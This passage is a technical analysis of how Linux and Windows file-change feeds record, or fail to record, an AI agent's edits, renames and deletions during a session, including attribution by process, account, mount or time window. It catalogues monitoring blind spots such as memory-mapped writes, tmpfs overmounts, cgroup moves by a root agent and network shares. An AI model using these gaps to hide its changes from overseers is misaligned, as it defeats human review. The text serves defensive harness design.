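`ReadDirectoryChangesW`, the live alternative on Windows, can hold far fewer changes than the USN journal. Paul and colleagues warn that the buffer used by `FileSystemWatcher`, the .NET class built on it, can overflow when many changes occur in a short time.

Each notification contains the file's path relative to the watched directory, at two bytes per character. If a notification takes about 100 bytes, a 64 kB buffer holds roughly 650. Deleting the 45,000 files and directories in 1.1 seconds would fill the buffer in about 16 milliseconds, unless the program read the notifications in time.

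An overflow also loses more notifications on Windows than on Linux, because Windows discards the whole buffer and not only the notifications that didn't fit. According to Microsoft's documentation, the call still succeeds but returns zero bytes. A program that checks only for failure won't detect the loss.

### Memory-mapped writes

A program can change a file without calling `write`. It asks the operating system to map the file into its memory, changes the bytes there, and leaves the system to copy them to disk. Databases and compilers' linkers sometimes work this way, and an agent can do it in a few lines of Python:

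```
import mmap
with open("config.yml", "r+b") as f:
    m = mmap.mmap(f.fileno(), 0)
    m[6:10] = b"9090"
    m.close()
```

Changing a file through `mmap` can make the same change as command 3 of the test script, but neither inotify nor fanotify reports the modification. The Linux man-pages list this as a limitation of both.

The listener should still receive some evidence of a change made through a mapping, because the program has to open the file for writing and both interfaces report when it closes such a file. In this example, the listener would get `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` without any `IN_MODIFY` before it, so it should treat the close event alone as a possible change. For a database that stays open all day, that event may arrive long after the session ends.

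It is less clear how the Windows journal treats mapped writes. The best available evidence is a small experiment in the blog post *NTFS Timestamps vs Memory Mapped File* (2019). Its writer copied test files of various sizes to a clean Windows 10 installation, then ran a program that mapped each file and added 127 to its bytes. The writer inspected the NTFS metadata before and after by booting the machine from a Linux disk.

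Every file's hash changed, so the new content had reached the disk. The timestamps and the field in which NTFS stores the USN of the file's latest journal record all stayed the same. For the smallest file, that USN was 101,740,432 both before and after the change.

If NTFS had added a journal record for the overwrite, that field should have changed. The journal was evidently active, because the copied files had different, increasing USNs. The result suggests that NTFS records nothing when a program overwrites existing bytes through a mapping. But this is one person's test on one machine, and the writer left reading the journal itself for later. The test also covered only overwriting, and the journal has a reason flag for changes that make a file longer.

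Comparing file sizes and write times before and after the session would find most changes that the journal missed, but not these, which leave the timestamps unchanged. Finding them requires comparing the files' contents or hashes of those contents.

### Hard links, mounts and network filesystems

**Hard links.** An inotify watch on a directory reports a change to a file only if the program reached the file through a name in that directory. If an agent edits a file in pnpm's store, a watch on the `node_modules` directory that holds another link to it produces no event. A watch on the file itself reports the edit, because it covers activity through any name. Only files with more than one name need their own watch, and `find . -type f -links +1` lists them, but a pnpm project may have tens of thousands.

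A fanotify mount mark misses changes made through another mount of the same filesystem. For example, if a listener on the host marks only the mount that contains `/home/ana/project`, and an agent in a container changes the same files through `/work`, the listener receives no events, not even for writes. inotify watches and fanotify filesystem marks don't have this problem.

An agent with sufficient rights might mount a filesystem over a directory, for example by running `mount -t tmpfs none build` to speed up a build. inotify reports neither the mount nor anything the agent then creates directly under `build`. The files already in `build` are hidden but unharmed. Events resume when someone unmounts the tmpfs, but the files created on it are then lost, and the feed has no record of them.

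**Network filesystems.** inotify and fanotify report only what programs do through the local machine's filesystem calls. If an agent on another computer changes a workspace on a file server, a listener on the user's laptop gets no events for those changes. The Linux man-pages recommend checking the files periodically instead. Some large storage systems don't offer inotify at all. *Toward Scalable Monitoring on Large-Scale* (Paul, Chard and colleagues, 2017) notes this about Lustre.

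inotify can't monitor the special filesystems `/proc` and `/sys`, through which Linux presents kernel settings as files. An agent running as root could lower inotify's watch limit by writing to a file in `/proc`, and inotify wouldn't report the write.

Kernels before Linux 3.19 had one more gap: `fallocate`, which reserves or frees space within a file, produced no events.

### Containers, virtual machines and WSL 2

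Agents often run in one environment while the user's files are in another. Whether a feed records a change then depends mainly on which operating system kernel carries it out. The table applies the rules above to four common arrangements. The results for shared folders also depend on the sharing software, so they need testing.

| Where the agent runs | Where the files are | Listener on the host | Listener beside the agent |
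|---|---|---|---|
| container on a Linux host | host directory mounted in the container | inotify watches and filesystem marks report the changes; a mount mark on the host's own mount misses them | inotify reports the changes, but a filesystem mark normally isn't allowed |
| Linux virtual machine | folder shared from the host | should report the changes, because a program on the host makes them on the agent's behalf | should report the agent's changes but not the user's edits on the host |
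| WSL 2 | Linux home directory | the Windows journal shows only changes to the disk image | inotify and fanotify work as on any Linux system |
| WSL 2 | Windows drive, under `/mnt/c` | the journal should record the changes | should report the agent's changes but not those of Windows programs |

The feeds work well with containers because a container shares the host's kernel, and therefore its inodes. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the user's edits on the host are remote changes to a listener inside it, like those on a network filesystem. The same applies to Linux containers on a Mac or a Windows PC, because they run inside a virtual machine.

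The Windows journal may contain even less about the Linux home directory in WSL 2 than the table implies. WSL 2 keeps the disk image open while it runs, so repeated writes add no new records, as with the development server's log. A day of an agent's work could appear as a single record showing that some program had overwritten part of a large file.

Before the agent's first command, a harness can test its listener by creating, overwriting, renaming and deleting a file in the workspace through the shell the agent will use, then checking that the listener received each event. This takes a fraction of a second and would reveal a listener on the wrong side of a virtual machine boundary or a mark on the wrong mount. The test would not detect gaps for memory-mapped writes or hard links, because those depend on how a program changes a particular file.

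## Can a feed tell which process made a change?

Only fanotify reports which process made a change, and only to a listener with administrator rights. It provides just a process number, so a harness needs further records to connect that number to a particular agent.

Suppose a developer, Ana, has `config.yml` open while an agent works in the same project. Within one second, her editor saves the file, a formatter rewrites it, and the agent runs `echo "debug: true" >> config.yml`. All three programs write to the existing file and close it. The last column of this table assumes equivalent programs on Windows.

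| Program | inotify | fanotify, with administrator rights | Windows journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's editor | `IN_MODIFY`, `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` | modified and closed by process 2101 | a series of records ending with a close |
| the formatter | the same | modified and closed by process 5230 | a series of records ending with a close |
| the agent's shell | the same | modified and closed by process 5244 | a series of records ending with a close |

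The inotify events show that the file changed three times, but not that three different programs changed it. If the listener had subscribed only to `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` and was briefly delayed in reading events, it might receive just one, because inotify merges successive identical events even when different processes caused them.

On Windows, the reason flags may differ slightly between a shell append and an editor's save, because an append only extends the file, while many editors truncate it first. This is weak evidence, since any program can append. If the editor still has the file open when the shell writes to it, NTFS combines the flags from both programs in one series of records.

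An inotify listener also has no easy way to tell events it caused from events other processes caused, according to the Linux man-pages. If a harness restores `notes.md` during a session, it reads events about its own write. It can keep a list of the writes it expects and discard the matching events. But if the agent changes `notes.md` at the same moment, the harness may discard the agent's event too.

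### Process IDs in fanotify

The `pid` field of a fanotify event contains a process ID, or a thread ID if the listener sets `FAN_REPORT_TID`. The event has no field for the user, so the listener has to look up the user under `/proc/<pid>`, which exists only as long as the process does.

For a listener without administrator rights, the kernel sets `pid` to 0 unless the listener itself made the change. A harness running under Ana's account could recognise the writes of its own edit tools if the same process did both the writing and the listening. All other changes, including Ana's saves, the formatter's rewrites and everything done by the agent's shell commands, would have a `pid` of 0. The harness already logs its edit tools, so the `pid` adds almost no information.

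The process ID also depends on where the listener runs, because the kernel translates it into the namespace of the process that reads the event. Linux containers usually have their own process ID namespace, where numbering starts from 1. The agent's shell might be process 17 inside its container and 5244 to a listener on the host, so a harness that logs 17 needs a table to match the two IDs. A listener inside the container gets 0 for a change that Ana's editor makes on the host, because the editor has no ID in the container's namespace.

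When a virtual machine uses a folder shared from the host, the host's listener gets the ID of the file-sharing program, whichever program in the virtual machine made the change.

Linux also reuses process IDs. It assigns them in increasing order up to a limit and then starts again from the bottom. The traditional limit is 32,768, though many current distributions allow about 4.2 million. A build that starts 500 processes per second would go through 32,768 IDs in about 65 seconds. A listener that looks up a process within milliseconds will rarely find the wrong one, but someone who reads "process 5244" in a log the next day can't tell which process that was, so the log should include the process's start time and command.

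### Commands that have already exited

A pidfd is a file descriptor that refers to one process and never to a later one with the same process ID. Since Linux 5.15, a listener can set `FAN_REPORT_PIDFD` to receive a pidfd with each event. According to Linux man-pages, this is meant to let the listener reliably determine whether the process has ended or another has taken over its ID.

The kernel creates the pidfd only when the listener reads the event. Before Linux 7.2, if the process no longer existed by then, the listener received `FAN_NOPIDFD` instead. It still got the process ID, but could no longer use it to look up the process.

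This limitation affects an agent's shell commands more than most programs, because commands such as `truncate` and `mv` finish within a few milliseconds. `rm -rf node_modules` runs for longer, but it can exit with a full queue of 16,384 events still unread. A listener that reads 10,000 events per second needs another 1.6 seconds to read them.

Since Linux 7.2, fanotify can produce a pidfd for a process that has already exited, because the kernel registers the process when it creates the event (AnonymeMeow (2026), in *[PATCH v5 2/2] fanotify*). The final release of 7.2 came out on 16 August 2026, according to Whittaker (2026), in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling*.

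Kernel developers disagreed about whether to do this for every listener that requests pidfds. In the discussion of an earlier version, AnonymeMeow (2026), in *[PATCH v2] fanotify*, Goldstein warned that the change might surprise existing programs and suggested limiting it to listeners that ask for thread IDs. Christian Brauner replied that the change only makes the interface more useful, since a listener can then get a pidfd for every event. Kara agreed, pointing out that a process could always exit after a listener received its pidfd but before the listener used it, and their view prevailed.

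A valid pidfd no longer proves that the process was still running when the listener read the event, though a listener written for older kernels may assume it does. An existing test expected the old behaviour, an error for an exited process, and the kernel test robot (2026), in *[linus:master] [fanotify] 82c6dd2047*, reported on 29 June that this test now failed.

A pidfd gives less information about a process that has exited than about one that is still running. Brauner mentioned only "various types of information" that the kernel keeps. In recent kernels this seems to include the exit status and the control group (a named set of processes that administrators normally use to limit memory and processor time), but not the command line or the parent process.

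The same release allows `FAN_REPORT_PIDFD` and `FAN_REPORT_TID` to be used together, according to the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/fs/notify, branch v7.2-rc1* (2026). That could help identify which agent made a change if one harness process runs several agents, each in its own thread.

### Merging by process

fanotify merges events only if they come from the same process, so Ana's save and the agent's append stay separate however far behind the listener is. Merging can still give a wrong impression of which program wrote last.

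In the kernel's code, a new event can merge with an unread event further back in the queue if both have the same merge key, which includes the process. Linux man-pages describes merging for consecutive events. Suppose Ana's editor saves `config.yml`, the agent's shell appends a line, and the editor saves again. If the listener hasn't read the first event yet, the second save merges into it. The listener then reads one event for the editor followed by one for the agent, so the agent appears to have written the final version. A harness should check the file's content before undoing the "last" change.

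Short-lived commands also fill the queue faster, because events from different processes don't merge. A busy listener may read a single event if one Python process opens, writes and closes `build.log` 500 times, but it gets at least 500 events if the agent's script starts a new process for each write.

### From a process to an agent's session

A process ID identifies a program such as `sed`, but both Ana and two different agents may run `sed`. To assign the change, a listener has to follow the chain of parent processes:

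| Process | Parent | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 4100 | 1 | the harness for session A |
| 6010 | 4100 | `bash`, running the agent's command |
| 6011 | 6010 | `python build.py` |
| 6012 | 6011 | `sed`, which changes `config.yml` |

The only process ID in the event is 6012. While all four processes are running, the listener can find each parent through `/proc`. If `python` exits first, the kernel gives `sed` a new parent, usually process 1, and the listener can no longer trace it to session A. The harness therefore needs a log that records each process's parent, start time and command as it starts. Linux's audit system or a BPF program can supply this, but again requires administrator rights.

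Control groups offer a simpler way to identify the agent's processes. If the harness starts each session in its own group, every process the agent starts belongs to that group and stays there when its parent exits. The listener only has to look up the process's group. An agent running as root could move its processes to another group, so this method is better suited to record-keeping than to security.

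Both methods find the process that made the change, but they don't always show who caused it. The build tool Gradle, for example, uses a long-running background process. If Ana's editor started that process and the agent later runs `gradle build`, the agent's command may pass the work to it. A process descended from Ana's editor then changes the files. Similarly, the formatter belongs to Ana, but if it reacts to changes automatically, it may be rewriting a file because the agent has just edited it.

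When an agent is built into an editor, the editor's process may write both the agent's edits and the user's. In that case, only the harness's log of tool calls can separate them.

### What the Windows fields contain

The USN record's `SourceInfo` and `SecurityId` fields don't distinguish Ana's changes from the agent's, though they might seem to identify who made a change. All three programs in the example would leave `SourceInfo` at 0.

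Microsoft's *2.3.62.2 USN_RECORD_V2* adds a rule for files that several programs change before the last close. A flag from the previous record carries over to the next one only if the thread making the new change also sets it. If a virus scanner marks its change as private data and the agent then changes the same file, the agent's record doesn't inherit the mark, so a listener that skips flagged records would still read the agent's record. However, each program sets the flag for its own changes, and NTFS doesn't appear to check that the flag is accurate.

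`SecurityId` belongs to the changed file, so at best it could lead to the file's owner, who may not have made the change. Files with the same security settings can share a `SecurityId`, and writing to a file doesn't change it.

In practice, `SecurityId` often seems to be 0, not a value like the 1,203 in the earlier example. Microsoft's specification requires it to be 0 in one kind of reply, but that rule can't apply to ordinary journal reads because it also sets the reason flags and timestamp to 0, and those have values in the journal. An administrator can check a particular machine by printing its journal records with `fsutil usn readjournal C:`.

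Windows can identify the process through its security log instead. If an administrator turns on file auditing for the workspace, Windows logs the account and process for each audited access. The harness would then have to match those entries to journal records by path and time.

### A separate account for each agent

A harness can run the agent under a separate user account, such as `agent-a`. A fanotify listener can then look up a process's account without tracing its parent processes, as long as the process is still running.

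With inotify or the Windows journal, only the files' ownership provides any evidence, and it covers few changes. On Linux, if Ana owned all the files at the start, the test script would leave this:

| Command | Owner afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1, create `gen/api/a.txt` | `agent-a` |
| 2, rename `util.py` | Ana |
| 3, `sed -i` | `agent-a`, because `sed` replaces the file |
| 4, truncate `notes.md` | Ana |
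| 5, delete `old` | no file left |
| 6, move `draft.md` to `/tmp` | Ana, or `agent-a` if `/tmp` is a separate filesystem |

A separate account works better when only `agent-a` has write access to the workspace, because every change must then come from that account or from root. However, Ana then can't edit the files while the agent works, which many people want to do. A separate account also fails if the agent can use `sudo` or hand work to a service that runs under another account.

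### A private mount or a container with one writer

A fanotify mount mark misses changes made through other mounts. Linux man-pages lists this as a bug, but a harness can use it to identify which changes came from the agent's side. The harness mounts the workspace a second time with `mount --bind`, restricts the agent to the second mount and marks only that one. The user keeps working through the original mount, so every event on the marked mount comes from the agent's side.

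Mount marks can't report creation, deletion or moves. The listener could add a filesystem mark in a second group to get all the changes and use the mount mark to label the agent's writes, but renames and deletions would remain unlabelled. A container normally receives its own copy of a mount, and a mark on the original doesn't cover the copy.

A container whose files nobody else uses avoids these problems. The harness copies the project in, and every change there belongs to the agent, so even inotify is enough. This fails once there is a second writer, for example if Ana connects her editor to the container or the harness starts another agent in it. When the agent finishes, someone must also copy the results back, and a feed on Ana's own project will then attribute all the changes to the copying program.

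### A working copy per agent

Giving each agent its own copy of the project lets a listener attribute changes by path. Everything below `/home/ana/agent-a` belongs to the first agent and everything below `/home/ana/agent-b` to the second. This works with all three interfaces and doesn't depend on process IDs.

The copies are often less separate than they look. Git's `worktree` command creates working copies that share one repository, so if an agent deletes a branch, the change appears in the shared `.git` directory. Package caches and `/tmp` are usually shared too. The first agent can also run a command in `../agent-b`, unless the agents have separate accounts or containers as well.

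### Time windows around commands

A harness can also log when each command starts and ends, and assign every change in between to that command. This needs no isolation.

Since Linux events have no timestamps, the harness can create a marker file in a watched directory before and after each command. inotify keeps events in order, so any event between the two markers happened during the command, even if the listener reads it a minute later. fanotify is less exact because a background process's later write can merge into an event from before the marker. On Windows, the harness can record the journal's next USN before and after the command.

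Other people's changes fall into the same window. If Ana saves a file in the workspace twice a minute on average, at random times, the risk depends on how long the command runs:

| Length of the command | Ana's expected saves | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.07 | 6% |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 10 | over 99.9% |

Matching changes to commands by time window is therefore reasonable for `sed` but nearly useless for a long build. The windows also overlap when a harness runs several commands at once.

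Background processes cause the opposite error. If an agent runs `(sleep 60; rm -rf build) &`, the shell returns immediately and the harness closes the window. The deletion happens a minute later, during another command or after the session has ended, so the harness attributes it to that command or to Ana. A development server that the agent leaves running can write files for hours.

If each command runs in its own control group, the harness can check for remaining processes before it closes the command's window. It can then wait for them, kill them or keep the window open. Killing them all would also stop a server that Ana asked for, so in that case it seems better to keep the group and attribute later changes using fanotify's process information. Timing mistakes matter less in a workspace where only the agent writes, because a change assigned to the wrong command is still attributed to the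 right agent.

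## Can events alone reconstruct a rename or a move?

Events alone can reconstruct an ordinary rename, because all three feeds report both the old name and the new one. Connecting the two names is harder with inotify than with fanotify or the Windows journal. Events are less informative when a rename replaces another file or moves a file out of the workspace.

### One rename in three feeds

Command 2 of the test script renames `src/util.py` to `src/helpers.py`. An inotify listener whose watch on `src` has the number 2 reads two events:

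| Event | `wd` | `cookie` | `name` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `IN_MOVED_FROM` | 2 | 5127 | `util.py` |
| `IN_MOVED_TO` | 2 | 5127 | `helpers.py` |

The kernel generates a new cookie for each rename and puts it in both events, so the listener can pair them.

A fanotify listener can get everything in a single `FAN_RENAME` event, which contains these records (H2 and H4 stand for real file handles):

| Record | Handle | Name |
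|---|---|---|
| old entry | H2, the directory `src` | `util.py` |
| new entry | H2, the directory `src` | `helpers.py` |
| the file itself | H4 | none |

The last record requires `FAN_REPORT_TARGET_FID`, and the listener must include `FAN_RENAME` explicitly in its mask. The `FAN_MOVE` mask in the earlier setup example requests separate `FAN_MOVED_FROM` and `FAN_MOVED_TO` events. These events have no cookie, so the listener would have to match them by the file's own handle.

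For the equivalent rename on Windows, the journal would contain three records:

| File | Parent | Name | Reason flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 404 | `util.py` | old name |
| 405 | 404 | `helpers.py` | new name |
| 405 | 404 | `helpers.py` | new name, close |

The file reference number connects a rename's records, even when records for other files lie between them. In *file system ops effects on mft records* (2014), a post on a Windows forensics blog, renaming `Eula.txt` to `eula_30.txt` with the `ren` command produced three records, all with the file reference 44657/3 and the parent reference 44361/32.

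Reason flags accumulate, but the old-name flag seems to be an exception. In a sample listing from Binalyze, it appears only in the record with the old name. A listener that reads only closing records therefore gets the new name, `helpers.py`, but not the old one, `util.py`. It can still recover the old name if its table lists files as well as directories, because 405 was `util.py` before the session.

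Live notifications on Windows also split a rename into two parts. Raymond Chen explains that a program using the extended version of the call can compare the file identifiers in the two parts to confirm that they belong together.

### Why pairing is harder with inotify

An inotify listener can't always tell whether an `IN_MOVED_FROM` event has a partner. Linux man-pages gives several reasons:

- Other processes' events may come between the two, in any number, although this is rare.
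- The kernel doesn't add the pair to the queue in one step, so a listener may read `IN_MOVED_FROM` before `IN_MOVED_TO` exists.
- `IN_MOVED_FROM` may be the last event that fits in the listener's buffer, which leaves its partner for the next read.
- If the agent moved the file to a directory without a watch, `IN_MOVED_TO` never comes.

The manual suggests a second read with a short timeout, but the missing event could still arrive after the timeout, however long it is.

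A wrong guess does little harm for a single file, but more for a directory. Suppose the agent runs `mv src lib` and then changes `lib/helpers.py`:

| Step | Kernel | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | queues `IN_MOVED_FROM` for `src` | reads it and finds no partner |
| 2 | queues `IN_MOVED_TO` for `lib` | concludes that `src` has left the workspace |
| 3 | queues `IN_MODIFY` for `helpers.py`, with `wd` 2 | removes watch 2 and its table entry |
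| 4 | | reads `IN_MOVED_TO`, adds a watch on `lib` and gets the number 9 |
| 5 | | reads `IN_MODIFY` with `wd` 2, which is no longer in its table |

The listener now can't determine which directory the changed `helpers.py` is in. The same problem affects every directory below `src`. Keeping the old table entries until `IN_IGNORED` arrives would save the event, but the listener would record it under the old path. Any change made between removing the old watch and adding the new one produces no event.

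### The 2014 exchange between Kerrisk and Kara

In April 2014, Michael Kerrisk and Jan Kara argued on the Linux kernel mailing list about how much it matters that inotify reports a rename as two separate events. Replying to Kerrisk's draft warnings about inotify, Kara said that the cookie the events share exists precisely to match them. Kerrisk answered that a listener still has to guess how long to wait for the second event.

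Kara thought that, at worst, the program would believe one file had left the watched area and another had arrived, and would have to inspect the new one. Kara considered this tolerable, but Kerrisk called it "actually very bad", citing the invalid watch descriptors.

Kara (2014), in *Re: Things I wish I'd known about Inotify*, replied that a program that believes a directory has arrived from outside must scan it completely anyway, so the scan makes up for the lost events. He added that the program needs the scanning code in any case, for directories that really do arrive from outside. He suggested that the occasional scan should be acceptable if the program's guesses were right 99.9% of the time.

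He also explained why the kernel doesn't keep the pair together. The notification code was designed to report on one inode at a time, and a rename can involve two directories. Developers would have to rewrite the code to handle both and check whether the same listener was watching them, which he called "doable but complex". The alternative was to lock the whole notification system during every rename, which would be slow.

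Kerrisk accepted all of this, and in his last message, *Re: Things I wish I'd known about Inotify* (2014), he admitted that he had probably put his case too strongly. He had tried to write an experimental program to track every event in a directory tree, leaving aside queue overflow, and the gap between the two rename events had "basically rendered that task impossible".

Kara is right about programs that need to know the current state of a directory, such as a search index. A record of an agent's session is closer to what Kerrisk was trying to build. A scan of `lib` finds the current `helpers.py` but doesn't show that the agent changed it after the rename. Kara's 99.9% was an illustration, not a measurement, but at that rate an agent that renamed 1,000 directories would have a 63% chance of causing at least one wrong guess.

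A listener that only keeps a record can avoid most of the guessing because it can wait to match the events. It can log both events with their cookies, leave the watch in place and update its table when `IN_MOVED_TO` arrives. The agent's next command normally starts after `mv` has finished, so its events come after both rename events. Any `IN_MOVED_FROM` without a matching `IN_MOVED_TO` by the end of the session is a move out of the workspace, unless the queue overflowed in between.

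For directories, `IN_MOVE_SELF` is a better signal than a timeout. In the kernel code, this event is generated for the moved object's own watch after the two rename events. If the listener reads it for `src` without having read a matching `IN_MOVED_TO`, the directory moved somewhere without a watch. This should work because one inotify instance keeps its events in order. Files normally have no watch of their own, so they lack this signal, but they also have no watch descriptor to invalidate.

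A listener has to remove its watches on a directory once it knows that the directory has left the watched tree. Otherwise, after `mv src /tmp/`, it would keep receiving events for files in `/tmp/src`.

### FAN_RENAME and its two sides

Seven years later, fanotify got roughly the rewrite Kara had described. In *Report more information in fanotify dirent events*, Goldstein (2021) wanted listeners to learn the old and new path of a renamed file "in a race free manner". He chose not to copy what he called the "inotify way" of joining two events with a cookie.

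Goldstein's first version added the new name to the existing `FAN_MOVED_FROM` event. The kernel already had the new name at that point in the code, and he considered the existing event useless to programs that look up the reported name, because the file is no longer there. Kara thought a separate event would be cleaner, and Goldstein came to agree. The result was `FAN_RENAME`. *Extend fanotify dirent events* (Goldstein, 2021) presented it as a replacement for cookies. The kernel still generates the old pair of events, and inotify receives only those.

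The two developers then had to decide what to report when a listener has marked only one of the two directories. Goldstein saw three possibilities: go back to the first version, report the rename if either directory has a mark, or report it only if both do. The second option raised a privacy problem because it might give a listener without administrator rights the name of a file in a directory it isn't allowed to read.

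Fanotify reports a rename if either the old or the new directory is marked, but the event includes only the marked side. If an agent moves a file from a marked directory to an unmarked one, the event has a single record with the old directory and name. According to Goldstein, the record's type shows whether it describes the old entry or the new one, so the listener can tell whether the file left or arrived. With a filesystem mark, the event always has both records.

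The kernel drops a `FAN_RENAME` event if either the source or destination directory has `FAN_RENAME` in its ignore mask, even when the listener has a filesystem mark. A listener that ignored renames in `/tmp` to reduce noise would therefore get no `FAN_RENAME` event when `draft.md` moved there from the workspace. `FAN_MOVED_FROM` doesn't have this problem, because the destination's ignore mask doesn't affect it. Goldstein told Kara that he hadn't implemented this behaviour deliberately and that it followed from how the existing code combines masks, but that he found it useful. For a record of an agent's changes, it seems safest to leave `FAN_RENAME` out of every ignore mask.

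Merging could also distort a sequence of renames. Suppose a program renames `a` to `b`, then `b` back to `a`, then `a` to `b` again, before the listener has read anything. The third event is identical to the first and comes from the same process, so the kernel could merge the two. The listener would then read only two renames, which end with the file called `a` instead of `b`. This can't happen with separate `mv` commands, because each runs in its own process.

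### Replacing a file by renaming another over it

In command 3, `sed` writes a temporary file and renames it over `config.yml`. An inotify watch on the directory reports something like this:

| Event | `name` | `cookie` |
|---|---|---|
| `IN_CREATE` | `sedK3xQ9a` | 0 |
| `IN_MODIFY` | `sedK3xQ9a` | 0 |
| `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` | `sedK3xQ9a` | 0 |
| `IN_MOVED_FROM` | `sedK3xQ9a` | 5128 |
| `IN_MOVED_TO` | `config.yml` | 5128 |

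When a rename replaces an existing `config.yml`, the watch produces no `IN_DELETE` for the old file. The events are the same as if no `config.yml` had existed before. To detect the replacement, an inotify listener therefore needs a list of the names in each directory, made before the session and updated from the events.

Many editors also save files this way. A listener that checks only for `IN_MODIFY` on `config.yml` will miss the change.

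Undoing the rename doesn't restore the old settings. If a harness moves `config.yml` back to `sedK3xQ9a`, the workspace has a temporary file with the new text and no `config.yml`. The old text was in another inode, which lost its only name when `sed` renamed the new file to `config.yml`, so the harness needs a stored copy to restore the old text.

The kernel's events about the replaced file concern its inode, not the directory. In Android's copy of the kernel source, a rename that replaces a file triggers an event for the old inode's changed link count, and a self-deletion event follows when the inode is removed. An inotify listener would need a watch on `config.yml` itself to receive these events.

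A fanotify filesystem mark should report both if the mask includes `FAN_ATTRIB` and `FAN_DELETE_SELF`. The earlier setup example didn't include `FAN_DELETE_SELF`. These events identify the replaced file by its handle and probably give no name, so the listener has to look the handle up in a table that includes files. The combination is useful:

- A link-count change followed by `FAN_DELETE_SELF` means that the old file no longer exists.
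- A link-count change alone means that the old content still exists, either under another hard link or because a process has the file open.

With the second result, a harness might find the original `config.yml` under its other name and copy the text back.

On Windows, the journal would record the temporary file's creation and growth, then its rename. If the temporary file has reference number 431 and the original `config.yml` had 406, the new-name record pairs `config.yml` with 431. A listener whose table lists `config.yml` as 406 can detect from this record alone that one file has replaced another.

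The journal should also contain a deletion record for 406. Microsoft's *2.1.5.15.11 FileRenameInformation*, part of a specification of Windows filesystem behavior, describes how the filesystem marks an existing target's name for removal during a rename. If that was the file's last name, a deletion record should follow. A harness should confirm this with a test file but not depend on it, since the changed reference number is enough.

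### Moves out of the workspace

Command 6, `mv draft.md /tmp/`, produces different events depending on whether `/tmp` is on the same filesystem as the workspace:

| Feed | Same filesystem | Different filesystems |
|---|---|---|
| inotify watches on the workspace | `IN_MOVED_FROM` without a partner | `IN_DELETE` |
| fanotify inode marks on the workspace | `FAN_RENAME` with only the old entry | `FAN_DELETE` |
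| fanotify filesystem marks | `FAN_RENAME` with both entries | creation and writing of a file on one filesystem, then `FAN_DELETE` on the other |
| Windows journal | old-name and new-name records with different parents | new file in one volume's journal, deletion in the other's |

Within one filesystem, an `IN_MOVED_FROM` event without a matching `IN_MOVED_TO` at least shows that the file still existed just after the move. If the harness stored each file's inode number before the session, it can use that number to search for the file. For example, `find /tmp -inum 7340112` would find `/tmp/draft.md` if that file had the stored inode number, even if the agent renamed it after the move. The search works only in directories the harness can read.

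If `/tmp` is a separate filesystem, moving `draft.md` there with `mv` produces the same inotify events as `rm draft.md`. A listener that also records reads would record that a program read the file first, but it would record the same for `grep` followed by `rm`. The copy in `/tmp` has a new inode, so searching for the old inode number won't find it either.

With fanotify marks on both filesystems, the listener can see that one process created `draft.md` in `/tmp`, wrote to it and then deleted `draft.md` from the workspace. This is better evidence of a move than the listener gets on Windows, where it can only compare names and timestamps across the two journals. Neither proves a move, because a program could write something else under the same name before deleting the original. The harness can find out by comparing the copy's hash with a stored hash of the original.

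The harness can reverse a move within one filesystem by renaming the file back, which leaves its hard links unaffected. To reverse a move across filesystems, it has to copy the file back into a new inode, which won't be linked to any other names the original had.

If the agent moves a file into the workspace with `mv ~/Downloads/data.csv .`, inotify reports an `IN_MOVED_TO` with no matching `IN_MOVED_FROM`. A harness could remove `data.csv` from the workspace but would have no record of where to return it. Deleting it would destroy the user's only copy, so a file moved into the workspace needs different treatment from one the agent created.

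### Directory renames

Renaming a directory changes the path of everything below it but produces events only for the directory. If `src` contains 300 files, `mv src lib` produces one pair of inotify events, one `FAN_RENAME` event or one set of journal records, and a single rename undoes the change.

The harder part is connecting files with their original paths. Suppose the agent runs these commands:

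```
mv src lib
mv lib/util.py lib/helpers.py
```

Someone reviewing the session wants to know that `lib/helpers.py` used to be `src/util.py`, but no single event contains both paths. The harness has to work backwards through the file's rename, from `lib/helpers.py` to `lib/util.py`, and then through the directory's rename to `src/util.py`. If it misses either event, it will treat `lib/helpers.py` as new and `src/util.py` as deleted.

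A stored list of inode numbers, file handles or reference numbers can be used to check whether a file was renamed or moved. If `lib/helpers.py` has the identifier that `src/util.py` had at the start, it is very probably the same file, whatever happened in between.

### Exchanged names

Linux can also swap two names in one step. Szeredi, in *vfs*, added this operation to the kernel, and newer versions of GNU `mv` offer it as `--exchange`. The kernel reports an exchange as two separate moves. For an agent that swaps `a.txt` and `b.txt`, an inotify listener reads:

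| Event | `name` | `cookie` |
|---|---|---|
| `IN_MOVED_FROM` | `a.txt` | 5129 |
| `IN_MOVED_TO` | `b.txt` | 5129 |
| `IN_MOVED_FROM` | `b.txt` | 5130 |
| `IN_MOVED_TO` | `a.txt` | 5130 |

Atomically exchanging `a.txt` and `b.txt` produces the same four inotify events as `mv a.txt b.txt; mv b.txt a.txt`. Both files still exist after the exchange, whereas the `mv` commands destroy the original `b.txt`. A listener that applies the events in order will therefore wrongly conclude after an exchange that `b.txt` is gone. It has to look at the directory afterwards to tell which operation happened.

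fanotify can distinguish the two if the events include the moved file's own handle. In an exchange, the handles in the two events differ. When the agent moves one file away and back, they are the same.

Programs on Windows normally swap the names of two files by using a temporary third name. The journal then records three renames, each under the reference number of the renamed file.

### Hard links

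An agent can get the same result as a rename by running `ln util.py helpers.py` and then `rm util.py`. inotify reports a creation and a deletion with no cookie to connect them, so `helpers.py` looks like a new file. A fanotify listener with `FAN_REPORT_TARGET_FID` gets the same handle in both events, and the Windows journal would show two hard-link changes with the same reference number. The harness can tell from either the handle or the reference number that the content survived.

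Renaming one hard link over another link to the same file produces no event on Linux. When both names refer to the same inode, the kernel returns early from the rename and leaves both names in place, so the record misses no change. Some versions of `mv` may then remove the old name themselves, which appears in the feeds as a deletion.

### What each feed can reconstruct

The table assumes that no events were lost. The fanotify column also assumes filesystem marks with `FAN_RENAME`, `FAN_DELETE_SELF` and the file's own handle. Both fanotify and the journal need a list of files and directories from before the session.

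| Case | inotify | fanotify | Windows journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| rename inside the workspace (command 2) | yes, by cookie | yes, in one event | yes, by reference number |
| one file replaces another (command 3) | only with a list of earlier names | yes, but not the old content | yes, but not the old content |
| move out, same filesystem (command 6) | the departure but not the destination | yes | yes |
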